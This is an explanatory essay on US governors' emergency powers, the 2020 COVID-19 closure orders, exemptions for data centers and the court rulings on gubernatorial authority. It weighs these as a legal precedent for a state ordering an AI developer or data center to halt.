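# US state governors' emergency powers and the COVID-19 business closures as a precedent for halting AI

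## What powers does a governor have in an emergency?

Every US state has a statute that allows its governor to declare an emergency and, while it lasts, issue orders that residents and companies must obey. Governors use these laws mostly for storms, floods and fires. In 2020 they used them against COVID-19, and most governors ordered businesses they judged non-essential to close. State executives had never stopped so much lawful commerce at such short notice. The closures are the obvious precedent for considering whether a governor could order an artificial intelligence (AI) company or a data center to stop.

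A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, a 2025 AI safety law, sets the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A data center is a building or campus full of servers on which companies train and run such models. Someone who believed that a model was about to help with a mass-casualty attack, or that its developer was losing control of it, would want the training run or the data center shut down within hours or days, and legislatures rarely act that fast.

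### The police power

A closure order rests on the state's police power, which is its general authority to make and enforce rules for public health, safety and welfare. Building codes, restaurant inspections and speed limits rest on the same authority. The federal government has only the powers that the US Constitution grants it, and the states kept the police power. *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, a history by Schwab, a former general counsel of Pennsylvania, cites *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), in which the Supreme Court counted quarantine laws and "health laws of every description" among the powers the states had reserved.

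Making rules of this kind is legislating, which state constitutions assign to the legislature. The governor ordinarily carries out the laws the legislature passes. But legislatures deliberate slowly, and some meet for only part of the year, so they pass emergency statutes in advance that let the governor use part of the police power while a disaster lasts.

Courts and lawyers disagree about how much lawmaking power a legislature may lend a governor. In *Newsom v. Superior Court of Sutter County* (2021), the California Court of Appeal held that the state's emergency statute allows "quasi-legislative" orders, which make or change rules much as a statute would, and that the state constitution permits this. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a law firm that represented closed businesses in a later case, argued in its *Ghost Golf v. Newsom Petition for Review* that the legislature may not hand over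 lawmaking power at all. Lawyers call the rule against handing over this power nondelegation, and some states' courts apply it much more strictly than others.

### An emergency statute, step by step

California's Emergency Services Act of 1970 has a typical structure for an emergency statute, but its wording gives the governor unusually broad powers. Several of the leading AI companies have their headquarters in the state.

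The governor can use the Act's powers only if the facts fit its definition of an emergency. The definition, as published on the legal reference site FindLaw, covers "conditions of disaster or of extreme peril to the safety of persons and property". The listed causes include air pollution, fire, flood, epidemic, riot, drought, cyberterrorism, a severe energy shortage and an electromagnetic pulse attack, along with a catch-all, "or other conditions". Labor disputes do not count. The conditions must also be beyond the control of any single city or county, or likely to become so, and require the combined forces of a wider region. A sudden energy shortage can instead qualify if it requires measures beyond the authority of the state's utilities regulator.

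Legislators have lengthened the list over the years. *Senate Bill No. 532* (LegiScan, 2018) added cyberterrorism, and a 2022 amendment, recorded in Counsel Stack's *California § 8558*, added electromagnetic pulse. AI is not on the list, though someone could argue that the catch-all covers it.

The governor then declares the emergency, which California law calls issuing a proclamation. Under *Government Code section 8625* (current text on Public.Law), the governor must find that the defined conditions exist. A mayor or county official must also have requested the proclamation, or the governor must find that local authority cannot cope. The proclamation can cover an area that the emergency is only "likely" to affect, so the governor can issue it before any damage occurs, and it doesn't need approval from a judge or legislator.

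The broadest of the powers that the proclamation gives the governor is in *Government Code section 8627*. It grants "complete authority over all agencies of the state government" and the right to exercise, in the designated area, "all police power vested in the state". The governor may use that power only to carry out the purposes of the Act, but also judges which orders are necessary. Governors now use the statute to respond to wildfires, but according to *It's time to amend the Emergency Services Act*, a California Constitution Center essay on SCOCAblog, legislators took this language almost word for word from the state's War Powers Act of 1943. That act was meant to let the state respond to a Japanese attack without declaring martial law.

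Orders under the Act have the force of law. They must be in writing, take effect at once and lapse when the emergency ends. The California Court of Appeal explained these rules in *Ghost Golf, Inc. v. Newsom* (2024), a suit by a mini-golf business and a restaurant. The restrictions had ended long before, but the court decided the case because the issue of the governor's power to "make law" could come up again in any type of emergency, whether or not it involved disease.

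Other sections grant narrower powers. *Government Code section 8571* lets the governor suspend a regulatory statute or an agency's rules after declaring that strict compliance would hinder the emergency response. The governor could use it to suspend a licensing requirement so that out-of-state nurses can work, but not to forbid a business to open, because that would impose a new rule and require other legal authority.

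In many states, that authority comes from an express power over places. Section 418.018 of the Texas Government Code, for instance, allows the governor to control who enters and leaves a disaster area, how people move within it, and "the occupancy of premises" there. Legislators wrote such clauses for evacuations, but in many statutes these clauses are the closest thing to a power to close a building. California's governor can instead rely on the general grant of police power.

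Under *Government Code section 8572*, the governor may also commandeer any private property or personnel the governor thinks necessary for the response, except newspapers, wire services and broadcasters. The state must pay "the reasonable value thereof" for whatever it takes or uses. The section doesn't require the state to pay owners who keep their property but have to stop using it, as the owners of closed restaurants did in 2020 and the owners of idle data centers would.

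Disobeying an order is a minor crime, punishable under Government Code section 8665 by a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in jail, or both. The fine would be trivial for a large company, so the effectiveness of an order against one would depend on the threat of jail for individual managers, a court injunction, or the company's willingness to comply.

California's Act sets no fixed time limit on a state of emergency. Under *Government Code section 8629* the governor must end it "at the earliest possible date that conditions warrant", and the legislature can end it at any time by concurrent resolution, a vote of both houses that does not need the governor's signature. Emergencies can last for years. The State of California's *Proclamation Terminating States of Emergency* (2026) ended 18 of them on a single day in March 2026, including one over dying trees that had begun in October 2015.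 Most of the others concerned fires and storms from years earlier. The COVID-19 emergency ran from March 2020 to early 2023.

The same Act does set deadlines for other kinds of emergency. Under *Government Code section 8624*, a governor's powers in a "state of war emergency" lapse unless the governor calls a special session within 30 days or the legislature is already sitting. When a local official proclaims a local emergency, the city or county's governing body has seven days to ratify it under *Government Code section 8630* and must then review it at least every 60 days. The Act requires no ratifying vote or special session for a statewide civilian emergency, however long it lasts.

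*Binding the Bound*, Weiss's 2021 survey of all fifty states' statutes, found that governors with more emergency power generally face more constraints. When the pandemic began, Pennsylvania's 1978 statute let the governor suspend laws, but a declaration expired after 90 days unless the governor renewed it, and the legislature could cancel it. The Massachusetts Civil Defense Act of 1950 gives the governor no power to suspend statutes and sets no time limit. California fits the pattern only loosely, since its governor has about as much power as any and faces no time limit.

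Weiss also identified a weakness in most of these laws. The legislature can usually end the whole emergency, but it has no procedure for changing a single order while keeping the emergency in place. Lawmakers who wanted disaster relief to continue and shops to reopen had to pass an ordinary bill, which a governor could veto.

### Public-health statutes

Many states have a second set of laws for outbreaks of disease, and these often empower a health official. In California, once a health officer reports a communicable disease, section 120140 of the Health and Safety Code allows the Department of Public Health to take the measures necessary to "prevent its spread", without a proclamation by the governor. During the pandemic the state relied on both sets of laws at once, and according to SCOCAblog, many business owners' lawsuits failed partly because of this second source of authority.

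The public-health laws vary in age and design. After letters laced with anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, lawyers at Georgetown and Johns Hopkins drafted the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act. Once a governor declares a public-health emergency under the act, health authorities can compel people to undergo examination, quarantine or treatment. The first draft allowed legislators to cancel a declaration only after 60 days and by a two-thirds vote. Civil-liberties groups and a conservative doctors' association objected, and the revised version let a simple majority cancel one at any time. By 2006, Weiss notes, 38 states had passed bills related to the model, although critics thought its drafters overstated their support.

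All of these laws apply only to a disease or something close to one. A governor facing any other danger has to rely on the general emergency statute.

### Power without a statute

Courts have found that governors have very little emergency power of their own, even though they are chief executives and commanders of their states' military forces. Schwab thinks governors should have strong emergency powers and that legislatures cut them back too far after 2020. But Schwab reports that state courts have generally read the constitutional clauses on executive power as adding nothing to what statutes grant, apart from whatever a governor needs to carry out an express power. Schwab quotes a 1917 treatise that described this as "little or no inherent executive power". Weiss found that virtually everything governors did about COVID-19 in 2020 rested on statutes.

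Martial law is a partial exception. Section 8574 of the *California Emergency Services Act* does not affect the governor's separate power to proclaim it. Martial law is a poor tool for closing businesses, though. In 1931 Governor Ross Sterling of Texas declared it in the East Texas oil field, where overproduction had caused the price of crude to collapse, and used the National Guard to shut wells and then to limit their output. The owners sued. In *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932) the Supreme Court acknowledged that a governor has wide discretion in an emergency, but held that courts may examine whether the facts justify how the governor used it. The Court found that the facts did not justify Sterling's actions. In *Moyer v. Peabody* (1909) it had been far more deferential to a Colorado governor who jailed a union leader during a strike, but *Sterling* is the closer match for an order halting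 AI because it involved a governor stopping private industrial production.

### Jacobson v. Massachusetts

A governor with statutory authority must still respect the US Constitution, and the starting point for those constitutional limits is a case about smallpox. Massachusetts allowed local boards of health to require vaccination when they thought it necessary for public health, with a $5 fine for adults who refused. The Cambridge board ordered vaccination in 1902, during an outbreak. Henning Jacobson, a pastor who said a childhood vaccination had made him ill, refused to be vaccinated or pay the fine, arguing that compulsion violated his liberty under the Fourteenth Amendment.

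In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 against Jacobson, who had challenged a vaccination requirement. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that liberty is subject to reasonable regulation for the common good, and that a community may protect itself against an epidemic that threatens its members. Jacobson had offered to prove that vaccination was useless or dangerous, but the Court considered this irrelevant because it was for the legislature to choose between competing medical theories.

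The case set a reasonableness test that favors the state. A court should strike down a health or safety measure if it has "no real or substantial relation" to its stated purpose, or if it is "a plain, palpable invasion of rights secured by the fundamental law". Harlan added that officials could overstep by acting arbitrarily or by going far beyond what public safety reasonably required. He also suggested that someone the vaccine would seriously harm might deserve an exemption.

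Government lawyers defending emergency orders have relied on *Jacobson* ever since, sometimes for more than it supports. The case involved a small fine, imposed under a statute that specifically authorized what the board did, and it didn't involve a governor or a business closure. The decision also predates most of the modern law of individual rights, under which courts demand much stronger reasons for some kinds of restriction, such as limits on speech or worship, than for others. And it has no bearing on whether state law gave an official the power to act in the first place.

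### Growth from the 1970s to 2020

Modern emergency statutes date mostly from the 1970s. In 1971 the federal government commissioned the Council of State Governments, an association of state officials, to help states plan for disasters, which led to the Example State Disaster Act of 1972. Schwab credits the act with moving state law from a focus on war to "all-hazards" planning, in which one declaration procedure and one set of powers cover every kind of disaster. States widely adopted it. Federal disaster aid gave governors another reason to declare emergencies, since in practice a state needs an active declaration to receive it. Over time, governors applied the statutes to slower problems. California's governors used theirs for oil shortages in the 1970s and a fruit-fly infestation in the 1990s, and between 2014 and early 2018 eight governors declared emergencies over opioid addiction.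 People rarely challenged the limits of these powers in court. No California appellate decision addressed the grant of "all police power" until 2021, half a century after it was enacted. There was also little precedent for governors closing businesses to stop a disease. During the influenza pandemic of 1918 and 1919, it was mostly local officials who shut theaters, churches and schools.

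## How did governors close businesses in 2020, and who was exempt?

Most closure orders came in the second half of March 2020. All fifty governors declared emergencies, the first time they had all done so over a single event. Schwab counts 43 who then ordered residents to stay at home, while the other seven only urged them to. Forty-seven states and the District of Columbia ordered non-essential businesses to close their premises. They all exempted essential businesses, meaning those that other people and companies depended on, but they defined "essential" differently.

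Alabama's health officer named the businesses that had to shut, such as arcades, nail salons and furniture stores, according to *Response to COVID-19* (2020), a survey of the state orders by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. Pennsylvania's governor closed every workplace except those on a list. California's governor told people to stay at home but exempted workers in certain sectors.

### Pennsylvania's "life-sustaining" list

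Governor Tom Wolf of Pennsylvania issued the state's order on Thursday, March 19. According to his office's press release, *All Non-Life-Sustaining Businesses in Pennsylvania to Close Physical Locations* (2020), businesses had until 8 p.m. that day to close, and enforcement would begin just after midnight on Saturday.

Wolf's order cites two sets of laws as its authority. Pennsylvania's emergency statute let the governor issue orders with the force of law and, under a clause like the one in Texas, control "the occupancy of premises" in a disaster area. Wolf had declared a disaster across the whole state two weeks earlier. Public-health laws let the secretary of health use isolation, quarantine and "any other control measure needed" to stop disease. The secretary issued a matching order the same day.

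The order covered any place of business that was not "life sustaining", whether or not the public went there, so it closed offices and factories as well as shops. It did not cover work that people could do from home. A software company could keep writing and selling software as long as its staff stayed out of the office.

Pennsylvania's closure order came with a list of exempt businesses, which state auditors later examined in *COVID-19 Business Waiver Request Program* (Pennsylvania Department of the Auditor General, 2021). The first version of the list divided the economy into 306 industry groups and marked each as open or closed. The groups were based on a standard classification that businesses already used for taxes and insurance. Data processing and hosting, the group that includes many data centers, could keep operating, according to a summary on JD Supra (2020).

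Many businesses were exempt for only some of their work. According to the state's answers in Mercer County's *Life Sustaining Business Frequently Asked Questions* (2020), a bicycle shop could repair bikes but not sell them in person. A pet store could sell supplies but not groom dogs, and a golf course could mow the grass but not admit golfers. Gun dealers could open by appointment for the parts of a sale that buyers legally had to complete in person.

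The list also kept changing. Wolf revised it the day after the order, letting laundromats, timber operators and certain manufacturers stay open, GantNews reported. By the end of May the governor's office had issued ten versions of the list, and the state had published 15 versions of the questions and answers. Business owners and officials had to check which version applied that day.

### Forty-two thousand requests for a waiver

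A business ordered to close could ask Pennsylvania's Department of Community and Economic Development for a waiver, but it had to stay closed while it waited. Applicants had to show that they did life-sustaining work or supplied a business that did. A waiver covered only the activities described in the application, so a firm that got one for its hospital orders could not use it to fill other orders.

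Department managers expected between a few hundred and a few thousand requests. They received nearly 2,000 emails in the first 24 hours, and the state hurriedly opened an online form on March 20, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2020). Wolf then postponed enforcement to the morning of Monday, March 23, because of the volume of requests, another law firm, Fisher Phillips, told its clients. The department had received 42,380 applications by the time the form closed on April 3. Spotlight PA (2021) reported the department's own count of the average, 2,800 a day.

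As many as 63 people reviewed applications on a single day. They ranged from executive staff to administrative assistants and had no formal training, but they held daily calls to compare notes. Government lawyers helped with difficult cases. The reviewers granted 18% of the applications and refused 40%. They decided that another 33% came from businesses that had been allowed to stay open all along. Nearly all the remaining applicants got a standard letter about the rules for their industry.

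The auditors reviewed 150 applications and found 45 of the decisions questionable. Two applicants never got an answer. Eighty of the 150 applications came from nine industries that the state generally kept closed, such as gyms, salons and florists. Of those 80, 54 received answers that were inconsistent with those given to similar businesses. The state treated early applicants differently from late ones, and certain key words in an application seemed to help. Reviewers did not have to record their reasons. For most of the two weeks, the form did not ask applicants to vouch for what they wrote, so 80% of applications lacked that assurance.

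The auditors also reviewed messages that legislators and lobbyists sent on behalf of 157 businesses. They found no sign of undue influence on the decisions, though some of those businesses may have heard back sooner. A spokesperson for the department told Spotlight PA that staff made every decision professionally.

The sample was small and leaned toward industries with hard cases, so the error rate across all 42,380 applications may have been lower. Even so, the results were erratic. Wolf could close the state's businesses in an afternoon, but sorting out the exceptions took dozens of people and was still going on in late April.

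### California's statewide order

California Governor Gavin Newsom issued Executive Order N-33-20 on the same day as Wolf's order. Newsom cited section 8627 of the Government Code, which grants the governor broad police power, and included a directive that the state's public health officer had issued under the Health and Safety Code. The order required all Californians to stay at home except as needed to keep federally designated "critical infrastructure sectors" running.

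The order therefore closed businesses indirectly. A bookstore, for example, shut because its staff and customers had to stay at home. California didn't need to write hundreds of categories overnight, because the federal government had already defined the sectors. Newsom kept the right to add more, as the law firm Jenner & Block (2020) noted, and the state issued a more detailed list of essential workers within days.

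Newsom's order had no waiver process like Pennsylvania's. A company that thought it qualified for an exemption could stay open, at the risk that local officials would disagree. The order also had no end date. The state first loosened it significantly on May 8, seven weeks after it was issued, by letting bookstores, clothing stores, toy stores and florists sell at the curb and letting the manufacturers that supplied them resume work.

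Counties could be stricter than the state. Six counties in the San Francisco Bay Area ordered residents to stay at home on March 16, three days before Newsom did, and some of their rules outlasted the state's.

### The federal list and the status of data centers

The federal list came from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect systems such as power grids and computer networks. Federal law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology.

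CISA published its first list of essential workers on March 19, within hours of the Pennsylvania and California orders. The agency wanted to help state and local officials restrict movement without cutting off services everyone relied on. CISA (2020) stressed that the list imposed no mandates on states or companies.

The first version, CISA's *Guidance on the Essential Critical Infrastructure Workforce* (2020), had 14 categories and was deliberately "overly inclusive". The communications and information technology category listed data center operators, including system administrators, electrical and cooling engineers, security guards, software and hardware engineers, and database administrators. It also covered janitors, people who supported cloud computing (computing power that companies rent over the internet), and suppliers of hardware and semiconductors for critical infrastructure.

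Later versions of CISA's list were broader. On March 28 CISA added three categories, including one for laundries and hygiene products, according to Gibson Dunn's *The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency of the Department of Homeland Security* (2020). Cleary Gottlieb noted that states had already made many of the same additions themselves, such as real estate services and hardware stores. The May 19 version, CISA director Krebs's *Advisory Memorandum on Identification of Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers During COVID-19 Response* (2020), extended to gun shops, landscapers and zoos. It listed data center operators "for all industries", people who built cloud infrastructure, and people who had to be on site to support online software.

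By August, most essential workers could already get to their workplaces, and CISA had turned to keeping them safe there. Its *Identifying Critical Infrastructure During COVID-19* (2020) added that people who maintained critical information technology should have "continued and unimpeded access" to their sites.

The list was only advice, but many governors made it law by writing it into their orders. Cleary Gottlieb's table shows that 31 states and the District of Columbia incorporated it and 16 states did not. Washington State copied some of its language without adopting it, according to Gibson Dunn, while Virginia and New Jersey did not appear to mention it. Pennsylvania told businesses that its waiver decisions were consistent with CISA's list, but the auditors found that the governor's office had used its own, narrower criteria and closed more businesses as a result.

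Data centers were generally exempt under either approach. Pennsylvania was stricter than CISA but still exempted data processing and hosting. Alabama adopted the federal list and then named "telecommunications and data centers" again in its own list. Florida exempted any business that dealt with its customers only by phone or online and delivered its products by mail or courier.

A technology company not covered by these exemptions could probably still have kept its servers on. Colorado, Delaware and several other places let closed businesses continue "minimum basic operations", which included security, payroll and whatever employees needed to work remotely. Pennsylvania had a similar rule. The orders were meant to keep people apart, and a data center needs few people on site for its size.

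None of the versions of CISA's list distinguished between kinds of computing, so a data center had the same status whether it stored hospital records or trained an AI model. Officials had little reason to make that distinction in 2020, but a governor issuing a halt order would have to, because many data centers do both kinds of work. That could mean judging exceptions under pressure, as Pennsylvania's reviewers had to, although for far fewer companies.

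CISA's list would not legally prevent a governor from closing data centers. It was advice for a pandemic, and the agency told states to add or remove categories as they saw fit. But in both the list and the state orders, officials treated data centers as something to keep running in an emergency, so the closures are a weaker precedent for shutting a data center than for shutting a restaurant.

### Warnings, fines and defiance

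The penalties for staying open were mostly small. In the states that come first in Cleary Gottlieb's alphabetical survey, the usual maximum fine was between $500 and $2,500, often with up to six months or a year in jail also possible. Alabama could add fines for each day a violation continued. The District of Columbia could also revoke a business's license, permits or certificate of occupancy, which a building needs before anyone can use it. Alaska was an exception, because prosecutors there could charge a company with reckless endangerment, which carried a fine of up to $500,000, or $2.5 million if someone died.

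Pennsylvania threatened penalties including fines, imprisonment, license suspensions and the loss of state loans and grants, but it told local officials to begin with a warning and to concentrate on places where people gathered. The criminal penalties it considered most directly applicable came from its disease-control and health laws, not from the emergency statute, so a governor responding to a danger from AI could not count on them.

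Most businesses complied. Some owners sued, arguing that governors lacked the authority to close their businesses or had violated their rights, and a few reopened despite the orders.

Shelley Luther reopened her Dallas hair salon in April 2020 and ignored a judge's order to close it. The judge sentenced her to seven days in jail for contempt of court. Two days later Governor Greg Abbott, whose order had closed the salon, retroactively removed jail as a penalty for violating it, and the Texas Supreme Court ordered Luther's release. In Michigan the state suspended the license of Karl Manke, a barber, but he kept cutting hair. In New Jersey police arrested the two owners of a gym that had reopened in defiance of the governor. The town council revoked the gym's business license, but the owners kept letting members in.

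These were small businesses with sympathetic owners, and each became a political cause. They are not typical, since officials settled most cases with a warning that nobody reported. But they show that when a warning failed, officials sought a court order or acted against the owner's license. A barber needs a state license to work, while a frontier developer does not need one to train a model. A data center does need building permits, however, and usually air-pollution permits too if it has large backup generators.

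### Tesla's factory in Fremont

The best-known dispute with a large technology company involved a county order. On March 16, Alameda County's health officer ordered non-essential businesses to stop operating, but Tesla kept building cars at its factory in Fremont, California, which had about 10,000 workers. The sheriff's office announced the next day that the factory was not an essential business and could maintain only minimum basic operations. After several days of talks, Tesla agreed to suspend production on March 23.

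In early May Newsom began letting manufacturers reopen, but counties could keep stricter rules. Alameda County told Tesla to wait, and on May 9 the company sued the county in federal court. It argued that the governor's order already allowed critical infrastructure businesses to operate, that Tesla was one of them, and that a county could not overrule the state. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, threatened to move its headquarters to Texas or Nevada.

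Two days later Musk announced on Twitter that Tesla was restarting production against the county's rules, and asked that if anyone was arrested, it be only Musk. The county told the company in writing to return to minimum basic operations but did not seek an injunction, and no police came to close the plant. President Donald Trump publicly took Tesla's side.

The county and Tesla reached a deal on May 12 that let the company prepare to reopen that week and resume full production as early as May 18 if it adopted additional safety measures. The Fremont police would check that it did. Tesla dropped its lawsuit on May 20. Nobody was arrested, and the company paid no fine for reopening early. It moved its headquarters to Texas the following year but kept the Fremont factory.

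This episode supports only limited conclusions. The county negotiated once Tesla decided to stop complying, but by then its order had stopped one of the country's most prominent manufacturers for seven weeks. The state was already relaxing its rules and the factory was likely to reopen soon anyway, so officials had little to gain from a court fight over a few days of production. They might have fought harder in March, when hospitals were preparing for a surge of patients.

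## When did courts find that governors had the authority to close businesses?

Courts usually found that governors had the authority to close businesses. The most important exceptions were in Michigan and Wisconsin. The highest courts in those states objected to letting a governor prolong an emergency without the legislature's consent, and to a health official's statewide closure order, issued without following the procedure for making rules.

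These lawsuits were about whether state law gave an official the power to issue an order at all. A business owner could win one without proving that the order violated anybody's rights. Judges had little precedent to work from. Parmet (2020), a professor of public health law, observed that no court in the previous century had needed to decide how far a state's powers extend in a public-health emergency.

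### A thousand lawsuits

People, businesses and religious groups filed more than 1,000 lawsuits against COVID-19 orders, and most failed. In a 2024 article in the journal *Health Affairs*, Michelle Mello of Stanford and two co-authors identified 112 decisions from March 2020 through March 2023 in which a challenger won on at least one claim, according to Stanford Health Policy's *US Court Rulings Constrain Public Health Powers During COVID-19 Pandemic*. Most of the winners had argued that an order violated their religious freedom or that an agency or official had exceeded the powers the legislature granted.

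The 112 decisions covered not only business closures but also eviction bans, mask rules and vaccination mandates, some of them federal, so one in nine is not the failure rate for closure orders. Because the researchers examined only the challengers' victories, their study can't show what made an order likely to survive.

*New Study Confirms Public Health Policy and Tools Were Weakened* (2024), a health-law blog post, quotes Mello and her co-authors' conclusion that judges had departed from earlier case law in surprising ways, especially on religious liberty and statutory authority. One of their examples is the Supreme Court's decision to block an eviction ban by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A federal statute lets the CDC take "other measures" it judges necessary to stop disease from spreading, but the Court limited those words to steps like fumigation and pest extermination.

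Most state courts continued to read public-health powers broadly, according to *Reclaiming Public Health Authority* (Adler, Parmet, Tvrdy and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a collection of more than 1,200 decisions. It lists three states whose highest courts found that an order exceeded an official's authority: Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. The Pennsylvania ruling, from 2021, concerned a health secretary's mask rule for schools, and the same court had upheld the governor's business closures in 2020. Schwab counts only one lawsuit, in Michigan, that permanently took an emergency power away from a governor.

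There is some evidence that judges' politics mattered. *Constitutional Challenges to Public Health Orders in Federal Courts* (Mok and Posner, 2022) examined federal civil-liberties cases that did not involve religion, through January 2022. Governments lost 14.2% of them. In those losses, judges appointed by Republicans were more likely to side with challengers over gun and property rights, and judges appointed by Democrats were more likely to do so over abortion. According to Schwab, Mello's study found a similar partisan influence. Mok and Posner's cases were about rights, however, so they are only indirect evidence of how judges decide whether a governor had the power to act.

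Eight rulings on that question cover most of the arguments:

| Ruling | Law in dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (Pennsylvania, April 2020) | Emergency statute of 1978 | Governor won |
| *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm* (May 2020) | Disease-control law | Health secretary lost |
| *In re Certified Questions* (Michigan, October 2020) | Emergency statutes of 1945 and 1976 | Governor lost under both |
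| *Beshear v. Acree* (Kentucky, November 2020) | Emergency statute | Governor won |
| *Desrosiers v. Governor* (Massachusetts, December 2020) | Civil Defense Act of 1950 | Governor won |
| *Fabick v. Evers* (Wisconsin, March 2021) | Emergency statute | Governor lost |
| *Newsom v. Superior Court* (California, May 2021) | Emergency Services Act of 1970 | Governor won |
| *Ghost Golf v. Newsom* (California, 2024) | Emergency Services Act of 1970 | Governor won |

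### Did the statute cover a pandemic?

Pennsylvania's emergency statute did not mention disease. It defined a natural disaster as a hurricane, tornado, flood, earthquake, fire, one of several similar events "or other catastrophe" that causes substantial property damage, hardship, suffering or possible loss of life. Governor Tom Wolf's authority to order closures depended on whether COVID-19 was an "other catastrophe".

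Five petitioners went directly to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court on March 24, 2020, five days after Governor Wolf's business closure order. They included a laundry, a public golf course and the campaign committee of Danny DeVito, a candidate for the state legislature. Wolf also wanted a quick answer and agreed that the court should take the case, according to the court's opinion in *Friends of Danny Devito v. Wolf* (2020).

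The petitioners relied on a standard rule for interpreting lists, under which a catch-all at the end covers only things of the same kind as the items before it. They argued that a virus is nothing like a storm or an earthquake. Justice Christine Donohue, writing for the majority, answered that the listed disasters themselves "lack commonality" (quoted by JD Supra), because some involve weather and others don't. The majority thought the disasters were alike in the harm they caused, and COVID-19 plainly caused harm of that kind. Donohue pointed to the rise in infections and deaths during the 20 days since the petition, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Pennsylvania High Court Ruling May Have Far-Reaching Impact on COVID-19 Disputes* (2020).

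The petitioners also argued that the statute let Governor Wolf control the occupancy of premises only within a disaster area, and that theirs were not in one because nobody had reported an infection there. The majority replied that the virus passed from person to person and could spread before anyone noticed symptoms, so the disaster area was the whole state, which gave the governor power over every workplace in Pennsylvania.

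The vote was 4–3 (HarrisMartin, *Pa. High Court Refuses to Invalidate Governor's COVID-19 Shut-Down Order*, 2020), but the three justices in the minority did not necessarily think Wolf lacked the authority. In his separate opinion in *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (Saylor, 2020), Chief Justice Thomas Saylor agreed that the circumstances were extraordinary but would have declined to use the court's rare power to hear a case directly.

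Massachusetts had a similar dispute over the wording of its Civil Defense Act, a Cold War law that allows the governor to declare an emergency over fire, flood, earthquake "or other natural causes". Salon owners, restaurants, a gym, churches and private schools sued Governor Charlie Baker in *Desrosiers*. They argued that the legislature had dealt with disease in a separate public-health law, which gives much of the responsibility to local boards of health.

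The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ruled unanimously for Baker. It held that a pandemic is a natural cause, but that a health problem qualifies only if it exceeds what local governments and health boards can handle. The justices also left open the possibility that COVID-19 would improve enough to stop qualifying, so under their reasoning a governor's authority can end as the facts change.

The Michigan legislature passed its Emergency Powers of the Governor Act in 1945, two years after riots in Detroit. The act applied to a "great public crisis, disaster, rioting, catastrophe, or similar public emergency" when "public safety is imperiled". Opponents of Governor Gretchen Whitmer's orders argued that the act covered only short, local emergencies like the riots that had prompted it. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that reading in *In re Certified Questions from the United States District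 Court* (2020). Justice Stephen Markman wrote that a fire does not stop being an emergency because it has burned for months, and that the words of a law can extend beyond the event that inspired it.

One of the seven Michigan justices, David Viviano, read the act more narrowly. He argued that "public safety" and "public health" have different legal meanings, and that a statute about safety did not cover an epidemic. The other six thought a disease that had killed thousands of people in Michigan clearly imperiled public safety.

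These courts gave little weight to what legislators had in mind decades earlier, which would help a governor who wanted to use an old emergency statute against a danger from AI. But the 2020 cases were easier because legislators in 1945 and 1950 knew about epidemics, even if they were thinking of riots and air raids, and because COVID-19 had already killed many people by the time judges ruled. None of these courts had to decide whether a disaster that experts only predicted was enough to justify using emergency powers. The wording of the catch-all would also matter more for AI, since a governor could fit it into California's "other conditions" more easily than into Massachusetts's "natural causes".

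Postell (2022), a political scientist at Hillsdale College, objects to this whole approach in *Emergency Powers and State Legislative Capacity During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Postell argues that when officials apply old, vague laws to unforeseen problems, they in effect make new law, and the public loses the bargaining and accountability that come with passing a statute. Federal courts have taken up a related idea, the major questions doctrine, which requires a federal agency to have very clear authorization from Congress before it decides an issue of great economic and political significance. The doctrine does not bind state courts interpreting state law, but a judge skeptical of a halt order could borrow the reasoning.

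### Had the legislature given away too much?

Even if a statute covered the danger, challengers could still make the nondelegation argument, which succeeded in Michigan.

In March 2020 Whitmer banned nonessential medical procedures, relying on both the 1945 act and the Emergency Management Act of 1976. Three medical practices and a patient who couldn't get a knee replacement because of the ban sued in federal court, and the judge asked the Michigan Supreme Court to decide what state law allowed. The answer also affected Whitmer's other COVID-19 restrictions, including those on businesses, because they rested on the same statutes.

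Markman's majority opinion used a sliding scale, under which the more power a legislature gives a governor, and the longer the governor can use it, the more precise the legislature's instructions must be. The majority found the 1945 act too imprecise by this standard. The act allowed orders "to protect life and property" on almost any subject, which the majority thought covered much of the state's police power. The orders lasted until the governor declared the emergency over, and they only had to be "reasonable" and what the governor considered "necessary", words that the majority thought gave no real guidance.

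Postell notes that the majority suggested such vague words might have been acceptable in a narrower or temporary law. The majority found the act unconstitutional because it combined those words with broad powers and no time limit. The justices decided that nothing workable would remain if they removed the offending part, so they struck down the whole act.

The majority also made the act harder to defend by refusing to read it as covering only local emergencies, short ones or dangers other than disease. Justice Viviano would have read the act narrowly and avoided the constitutional question. Once the other justices rejected that reading, Viviano joined the majority, making the vote 4–3.

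Chief Justice Bridget McCormack wrote the main dissent. She argued that courts applying this doctrine had struck down only laws that contained no standards at all, and that the 1945 act had several. The act required a public emergency, or reasonable fear of an immediate one, and a danger to public safety. Orders had to be reasonable and necessary, and had to protect life and property or bring the emergency under control. McCormack thought these standards were as precise as the subject allowed, since a legislature can't describe in advance what an unknown disaster will require. Justice Richard Bernstein added that people could still challenge individual orders.

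McCormack had the better argument about precedent. A legal scholar quoted by Schwab observed that Michigan's courts had never before used the nondelegation doctrine to strike down an entire statute. In a second case, brought by the legislature, McCormack complained that the majority had relied heavily on a nonbinding dissent by US Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's order. In that dissent, from *Gundy v. United States* (2019), Gorsuch argued for much tighter limits on what Congress can delegate.

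The majority's point about duration is harder to answer. The 1945 act gave the legislature no way to end an emergency except by passing a new law, which Whitmer could have vetoed.

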